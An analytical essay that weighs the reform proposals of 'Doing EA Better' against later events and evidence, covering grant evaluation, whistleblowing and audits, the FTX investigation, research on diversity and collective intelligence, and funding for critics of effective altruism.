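"Doing EA Better" found no good information on whether grantmakers could predict which projects would succeed, or were getting better at it. It proposed that funders commission outside evaluations and release any internal ones. In a simple version, grantmakers would write down the probability that each project will reach a stated goal. An outsider could later check whether projects given a 70% chance succeeded about 70% of the time.

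The Transformative AI Fund plans a weaker measure, which is to publish quarterly reports with breakdowns of its grants, an assessment of their impact and explanations of some decisions. It promised the first report before the end of 2026. The reports should be useful to donors, but the fund will be assessing its own grants.

Even an outside evaluator would struggle to judge how good rejected projects would have been, because many never happen. To help with this, "Doing EA Better" proposed that funders screen out the worst applications and those made in bad faith, choose some of the winners from the rest by lottery, and compare the results with those of ordinary grants. The lotteries were also meant to reduce bias and the tendency to fund safe, conventional research.

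Some research funders already award some grants partly by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among eligible proposals for its Explorer Grants since 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to choose between applications of similar quality near the funding line. The New Zealand scheme is closer to what "Doing EA Better" proposes.

A funding lottery would be easy to run, but comparing its results with those of grantmakers would be harder to interpret than *Doing EA Better* suggested. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says that most early-stage projects achieve little and an occasional great success makes up for the rest. Suppose that 2% of randomly chosen projects turn out to be great successes, and that grantmakers do twice as well, at 4%. With 100 grants in each group, the lottery would match or beat the grantmakers about 27%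 of the time. The Long-Term Future Fund made just over 820 grants in about nine years, so a fund of its size would need years to learn much from the great successes alone. It could measure something more common, such as whether projects finished what they had promised, but that would be weaker evidence of whether they were worth funding.

### Whistleblowers, audits and an ombudsman

The main proposals on oversight in "Doing EA Better" were legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers, public lists of past and present funding sources, regular independent audits, and a study of whether EA should have an ombudsman (an independent official who looks into complaints).

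The reform project by Wise, Gooen and Donald was the most direct attempt to work through ideas like these. Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries, including board members, current and former leaders, and experts on whistleblowing. Wise also read nearly everything about reform posted on the Forum in the previous year, while Donald compiled a separate long list of ideas. About a dozen other people commented. The work took about two person-months. The team regretted first calling itself a taskforce, because the name made it sound more official and thorough than it was.

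Wise reported few clear wins. Often some thoughtful people found a reform promising while others thought it might do more harm than good. Apart from the conflict-of-interest advice, the team produced guidance on boards, a resource on whistleblowing and a collection of lessons from organisations whose leadership had gone badly wrong, all listed under *2023 project on reforms in EA*. It also recommended larger projects that it had no capacity to carry out:

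- more capacity to investigate suspicious people and organisations
- shared risk management across EA
- better help with staff policies
- a full investigation of EA's links with FTX

A commenter on *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* questioned the team's impartiality because Wise worked on CEA's community health team, which handles complaints about people in EA. Donald's job at Open Philanthropy raises a similar question. The team was open about the problem. Wise and Gooen suggested an alternative to the community health team for cases involving the leaders of EV or Open Philanthropy, since a team shouldn't be expected to police its own bosses or main funders.

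Their list also comes closest to the study of an ombudsman that "Doing EA Better" wanted. They cite government ombudsmen with real powers, such as Finland's, as a model for a new investigation team. They say the job is hard to fill in EA because the person needs good judgement and the community's trust, but must not depend on EV or Open Philanthropy. They also report that several earlier projects of this kind failed because people burned out or made decisions others thought were bad. These findings are useful but take up only a few notes in a long document.

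On whistleblowing, Wise and Gooen suggested that confidentiality agreements could include an exception for reports made through a particular channel, and that funders could say publicly that they disapprove of retaliation. Some retaliation is hard to stop, such as a bad reference from a former employer. They also found it hard to distinguish whistleblowing from breaches of confidence that do the public little good. The resource they produced can help someone decide where to report a problem, but it doesn't provide the money for lawyers that "Doing EA Better" asked for.

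Several changes at EV resemble the reforms proposed in "Doing EA Better". EV revised its whistleblowing policies to protect people better and formalised conflict-of-interest reporting for board members and chief executives. EV's American charity also replaced its auditor and got better advice. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Robinson traced some of the reforms directly to the FTX collapse, others to the scrutiny that followed, and others to separate problems, such as allegations of sexual misconduct against a board member. Robinson's explanation gives no reason to credit "Doing EA Better" with the changes.

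The audits that EV improved were financial. "Doing EA Better" argued for auditing on the grounds that EA had grown out of evaluating charities and should hold itself to the same standards, which suggests that outsiders were also meant to assess whether each organisation's work did any good. EV went further than the list in one respect, when its boards decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations, partly because a legal threat to one project put the others at risk.

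Publishing funding sources is easy for an organisation that knows who its donors are, but some donors want to stay anonymous. *Closing the LTFF* names Moskovitz, the investor Jaan Tallinn and another fund as participants in the first Lightcone Commons round, along with several anonymous donors. Under the proposed rule, those donors would have to agree to be named or give elsewhere. An organisation could instead publish the size of each anonymous gift, which would at least show how much it depended on any one donor.

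The sharpest disagreement about oversight was over FTX. EV hired the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of documents and messages. The firm found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud. EV has published no further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. Wise's team wanted a broader investigation, partly because EV's had a limited scope and might never be published. Gooen thought no EA organisation had taken responsibility for one. Open Philanthropy was something of a competitor to FTX's foundation, CEA had received a lot of its money, and funders generally dislike being investigated.

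Robinson opposed a public investigation, partly because people with damaging information had legal and personal reasons to withhold it, and an investigator who promised them anonymity could not then publish enough to convince anyone. Sceptics would also distrust an investigator from inside EA, while one from outside might not understand the community. These objections are strong against an inquiry into who knew what, but weaker against a review of procedures, such as how EV vetted donors or budgeted for promised grants, because such a review need not blame anyone by name. Robinson discussed that option too, comparing it to how the aviation industry studies accidents, but doubted it would uncover much new information. Cost was another objection, since Mintz's investigation and related work had already run up over $750,000 in legal fees.

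## Membership, identity and outside disciplines

ConcernedEAs also wanted to change who joins EA, what its members read and how much of their lives it takes up.

### Who joins and who gets hired

ConcernedEAs asked EA organisations to select for diversity of academic discipline, profession, class, race, nationality, gender, philosophy and politics when hiring, making grants and recruiting. Recruiters would go to a wider range of universities, and funders of student groups would give less weight to a university's prestige. Employers would stop requiring previous involvement in EA and stop writing job adverts as if every applicant identified with it. For middle and senior research posts, they would prefer an expert in the subject to a highly value-aligned or prominent EA. New staff would still have to care about doing the most good. ConcernedEAs accepted that colleagues need some beliefs in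 common, but saw no immediate danger of EA becoming too diverse.

"Doing EA Better" described the average EA, whom it called "Sam", as a white man in his twenties or thirties who had studied philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university. Several of its authors admitted that they fitted this description very well.

The movement's own surveys support much of this description. In the 2024 EA Survey, 68.8% of respondents were men, 75% were white, and the median age was 31, up from 25 in 2014. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* had found 71% men and 76% white, so these shares barely changed in four years, although recent joiners include a higher share of women. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 20% of respondents had attended one of the world's top 20 universities as undergraduates, and 72% placed themselves on the left or centre-left. The 2020 survey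 had 2,166 valid responses and the 2024 survey about 1,850, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* With voluntary samples of this size, a shift of a point or two may only reflect who took part.

### Does diversity make groups think better?

ConcernedEAs thought EAs put too much effort into reasoning well as individuals. They argued that a group's composition, structure and norms matter more, and relied on research into collective intelligence, a group's ability to solve problems together. One of their two main sources was a summary by Yang and Sandberg (2022), *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*.

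An invented example shows how similarity can make a group's estimate less accurate. Ten people estimate a number, each is typically off by 10, and the group takes the average. If their errors are independent, many cancel out and the average is typically off by about 3. If they share assumptions, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 7. Three people with independent errors would do better, at about 6. Skill matters too, because if those three were each typically off by 15, their average would be off by about 9.

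Yang and Sandberg report that diversity in knowledge and ways of thinking produces a "diversity bonus" in experiments, models and real problem-solving. *Doing EA Better* went much further and recommended diversity on "essentially all dimensions". Halstead called this clearly false. He pointed out that people who make the argument rarely ask for more Trump supporters or religious fundamentalists, and that Catholicism is far more diverse than EA, though in his view Catholics don't reason better. ConcernedEAs conceded that they had overstated the point.

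Halstead also cited research that traced a group's performance mainly to its members' intelligence. The best-known opposing study is Woolley and colleagues' *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010). They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as thinking of uses for a brick, solving visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip. Some groups did well at most of the tasks, and a single factor explained 43% of the variation in performance. This factor was not strongly correlated with the average or highest individual intelligence in the group.

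According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study, *Evidence from a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, the researchers formed the 192 groups at random. Groups did better when their members scored well on a test of reading emotions from pictures of eyes, and when they included more women, who scored higher on the test. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* later found that the test predicted results equally well for groups that met online and groups that met face to face.

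Even if all this is right, it only weakly supports diversity. The groups improved with more women, not with a more even mix of men and women, and the result has no bearing on diversity of discipline, class or politics.

Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, tried to replicate the finding in three studies with 312 people and came to the opposite conclusion. Individual IQ explained around 80% of the differences between their groups. Later work falls somewhere in between:

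- Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, pooled eight samples with 857 groups. The collective intelligence factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on other group tasks, which means it accounted for about 7% of the variation.
- *High-performing teams* (Rowe and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 students and found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, social perceptiveness or the share of women. But 85 students make at most 42 groups, which is too few to detect a modest effect reliably. The paper also cites a correlation of 0.31 between members' average intelligence and group performance from earlier research.
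- *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) studied pairs and found that ability and confidence both mattered, along with a little social sensitivity.

Individual ability therefore seems to matter much more than ConcernedEAs suggested. However, these studies tested small groups on short tasks, so it is hard to know how far either side's results apply to thousands of people who spend years on questions such as the risk from AI.

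Mixed teams also have drawbacks. Disagreement about a task can improve the work, but personal friction and clashes of values tend to harm it. Halstead had found organisations with both EAs and non-EAs much harder to work in. If one colleague wants to slow AI down and another wants to speed it up, they will struggle to achieve anything together. Yang and Sandberg partly support him, saying that diverse groups need a commitment to common goals.

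The evidence is strongest for hiring people who share an organisation's goal but have different training, which is close to what the hiring proposal recommends. It is much weaker that a mix of races or ages would by itself improve EA's reasoning. ConcernedEAs also made a separate moral argument for that kind of diversity, objecting to a small group of similar people making major decisions about humanity's future when the poor of the Global South would suffer most in almost any catastrophe.

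### Experts, reading lists and peer review

The argument for experts is in tension with the argument from collective intelligence. If individual skill matters little, finding the best-qualified person is less important, and Yang and Sandberg cite work in which diverse non-experts outperformed a group of similar experts. A team of economists could satisfy both arguments by hiring a historian, but hiring a tenth economist instead of an EA with no special training would add expertise and little diversity.

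An employer also has to decide which experts count. *Doing EA Better* complained that EAs quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the dangers of AI but ignore equally eminent earth-system scientists, such as Tim Lenton and Johan Rockström, on the dangers of climate change. Halstead, who had written at length on climate risk, answered that his view was in line with climate economics, and that his critics were ignoring those experts in favour of others. ConcernedEAs replied that economic models work badly for the extreme cases that matter most to existential risk. Both sides were deferring to experts, so a rule of favouring experts wouldn't have settled the argument.

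ConcernedEAs also complained that reading lists consisted overwhelmingly of work by a few EA thinkers, such as William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, and left out most academic papers by anyone else. They said some blog posts had become standard references although their writers had little training in the subject, had sometimes spent 30 hours or less on the research, and often didn't see their work as authoritative.

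"Doing EA Better" proposed using blog posts to open discussions but relying on peer-reviewed research for teaching and important decisions. For the most central questions, organisations would commission a structured survey of experts. In one version, the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates with their reasons, read each other's and revise their own over several rounds. Such a survey costs more and takes longer than a blog post, so it makes sense for a decision about millions of dollars but not for every small grant. It also wouldn't be much use where the experts all come from one school of thought.

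### EA as part of a life

ConcernedEAs wanted people to treat EA as a set of questions, such as what it means to do the most good, rather than a set of answers, such as that AI is the top priority and biological risks perhaps the second. They also advised EAs not to make the movement the centre of their lives, and to build friendships and careers outside it.

This advice follows from the paper's account of self-censorship, since someone with a job offer and friends outside EA has less to lose by annoying a grantmaker.

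An individual can follow this advice without a budget or anyone's permission. It is hardest for those who need it most, since a researcher living from one EA grant to the next has little time to build a career elsewhere. Checking whether EAs in general have followed it is harder still, because there is no baseline or target, and people who make EA a smaller part of their lives may also stop answering its surveys. An outsider also can't easily tell whether someone treats EA as a question, because a person who reconsiders which problem matters most may honestly reach the same answer as before.

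### What other disciplines would change

Most of the neglected fields that *Doing EA Better* lists are relevant to existential risk. One is disaster risk reduction, the study of how to limit the harm from events such as floods and earthquakes. ConcernedEAs knew of a young EA with a background in this field who wanted to work on existential risk. Other EAs repeatedly advised this person to switch to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

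Disaster researchers distinguish hazards, such as earthquakes, from vulnerabilities, such as weak buildings. Risk depends on both. According to ConcernedEAs, EAs usually list hazards, estimate how likely each is to cause an existential catastrophe, and work on them separately. Disaster researchers gave up this approach decades ago and now put much more effort into reducing vulnerability. Food reserves, for example, could save lives after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an unforeseen disaster. Yang and Sandberg make a similar point with a tightrope walker, who gains more from a balancing pole than from trying to stop every gust of wind.

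This approach would help less against a hazard that would kill people however well they had prepared, and some EAs fear that advanced AI is such a hazard. ConcernedEAs accepted that tackling a particular hazard might sometimes be best, but wanted a detailed assessment to show this first.

Foresight, the second field, is the study of possible futures through scenarios, war games and similar exercises. Its practitioners explore what might happen before they assign probabilities, because nobody can estimate the chance of something they haven't thought of. ConcernedEAs knew of no EA who had put a probability on the collapse of FTX. They said a simple exercise, such as mapping what EA depended on, would easily have revealed the danger. The exercise probably would have shown how much EA stood to lose, though it wouldn't have uncovered the fraud.

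"Doing EA Better" argued that EAs relied too heavily on forecasting, though it didn't propose abolishing it. Yang and Sandberg, one of its main sources, are more favourable. They present forecasting tournaments as a success for collective intelligence, with short- and medium-term forecasts that are consistently better than those of individual experts. That still leaves plenty of room for foresight in existential risk, where the questions are often long-term and poorly defined.

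Robust decision-making, the third field, deals with choices where people can't agree on the probabilities. Planners test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. *Doing EA Better* gives the Colorado River Basin and the Dutch "Room for the River" programme as examples of its use in policy.

The table illustrates the choice with invented numbers. One plan puts everything into preparing for a particular future, and the other spreads the money.

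| Plan | Pays if that future happens | Pays if it doesn't | Expected value at 20% | Expected value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Spread | 40 | 35 | 36 | 37.5 |

If the future has probability *p*, the concentrated plan has an expected value of 100*p*, and the spread plan has 40*p* + 35(1 − *p*), or 35 + 5*p*. The two are equal when 95*p* = 35, so the concentrated plan is better only if *p* is above about 37%. If experts' estimates of *p* run from 10% to 60%, the concentrated plan's expected value ranges from 10 to 60, while the spread plan's ranges only from 35.5 to 38.

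This is the attraction of a robust plan, but "robust" can mean different things. One standard favors the plan with the better worst case, which is the spread plan, at 35 against 0. Another favors the plan that minimizes the most a planner could lose by choosing wrongly. Spreading the money gives up 60 if the future happens, and concentrating it gives up only 35 if it doesn't, so the concentrated plan wins by this standard. A funder who adopted robust decision-making would still have to choose a standard, and might end up defending a large bet on AI.

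In April 2024, an EA Forum post introducing these methods, *A Gentle Introduction to Risk Frameworks Beyond Forecasting*, linked back to "Doing EA Better" and scored 83 points. This shows that some EAs wanted to learn about the methods, but not that any funder used them to choose grants.

### Paying for criticism

ConcernedEAs wanted EA funders to pay for work that criticises them. Funders would offer known critics about a year's funding to write at length, and would commission experts to investigate EA's core beliefs. Paid red teams would include people who had left EA or never belonged to it. Independent people would run the proposed counter foundation on its own donations, but its minimum size would be linked to EA's other spending. ConcernedEAs didn't explain who would make up the difference if donations fell short. If EA funders did, the foundation would depend on the people it investigated.

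EAs already pay for more criticism than this might suggest. A March 2026 instalment of Thorstad's *Getting it right* on the subject mentions a $120,000 contest for criticism on the EA Forum in 2022 and a $225,000 contest in 2023 for challenges to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. When Thorstad, himself a critic, asked the funding platform Manifund to support his blog, within a day it gave him twice what he had requested. The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays for his current research, and at least 115 posts on the Forum discuss his work. He concludes that very few groups do as much to encourage criticism of themselves, but accepts that many critics feel EAs could have treated them better.

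This is good evidence that a deep critic can get EA money. It can't show how many others never applied, and Thorstad is judging a movement that helps pay him. One of ConcernedEAs' best examples also comes from the 2022 contest. A pseudonymous entry, *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. It didn't win a prize, and FTX collapsed later that year.

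Contests may also favour shallow critiques, because a judge can check a corrected number more easily than an attack on the whole approach. GiveWell expected one entry to its own contest to change its cost-effectiveness estimate for a water treatment programme by roughly 5 to 10%. That is useful, but it closely resembles the example of a shallow critique in *Doing EA Better*. Grants to individual critics, like Thorstad's, come closer to what ConcernedEAs wanted. None of his examples is a permanent, independent body like the counter foundation.

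### Would it still be EA?

Halstead thought the reforms would turn EA into something like standard left-wing environmentalism, which already has far more money. Other commenters agreed, citing the proposals on postcolonial criticism, indigenous worldviews and critiques of capitalism. ConcernedEAs replied that few of them identified with left-wing environmentalism and that most of their claims had nothing to do with it. They expected EA to keep its focus on impact, its comparison of causes and willingness to use numbers. Another commenter argued that if a left-wing position was correct and made EA more effective, EAs should adopt it.

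That last point is fair, but a political reputation has drawbacks even when the positions are right. Conservatives may stop joining or donating, and politicians may dismiss EA's advice on existential risk because they associate EA with the other party.

The effect on EA's politics would depend on which kind of diversity organisations chose. In 2019, 72% of members were on the left or centre-left, so an employer who wanted a wider range of political views would look for conservatives. Recruiting more women and people from ethnic minorities could have the opposite effect in the United States. One commenter cited polling by the Pew Research Center in which white men with degrees split 48% Democratic to 46% Republican, while women with degrees leaned Democratic by 65% to 30% and black Americans by 83% to 10%. The reply was that party labels obscure differences in political views, since black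 Democrats are half as likely as white Democrats to call themselves liberal, and that people from other countries would bring politics that fit neither party.

The objection has some force against the suggested reading, which clearly leans left, but little against disaster planning or robust decision-making, which a conservative water authority could use as easily as anyone else.

A second objection concerned what would happen if organisations adopted several reforms at once. If an EA organisation hired many non-EAs and then let its staff control it, one commenter wrote, it would no longer be an EA organisation. Another commenter suggested several safeguards:

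- hire only outsiders who share the organisation's basic aims, and limit their number
- choose outsiders with varied views, so that they don't all pull in the same direction
- require a supermajority for certain decisions
- keep an EA-aligned board that can step in
- bring experts in as contractors or collaborators without a vote

Organisations could also choose between the two reforms, with some hiring more outsiders and others giving their staff control.

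A supermajority rule would protect an organisation's mission quite well. Suppose that 12 of its 30 staff are outsiders and that changing the mission takes two-thirds of the votes, or 20. The outsiders would have to persuade at least eight of the 18 EAs to change it. But the 12 outsiders could also block any change that the EAs wanted.

A board that could overrule the staff would be a stronger safeguard, but it would restore much of the top-down control that ConcernedEAs wanted to remove. Whether an organisation needs such a board depends on what it is trying to protect. If it is trying to protect the aim of doing the most good, outsiders who share that aim are no threat. They may well vote against longtermism or the priority of AI, but ConcernedEAs wanted EA organisations to be open to that.
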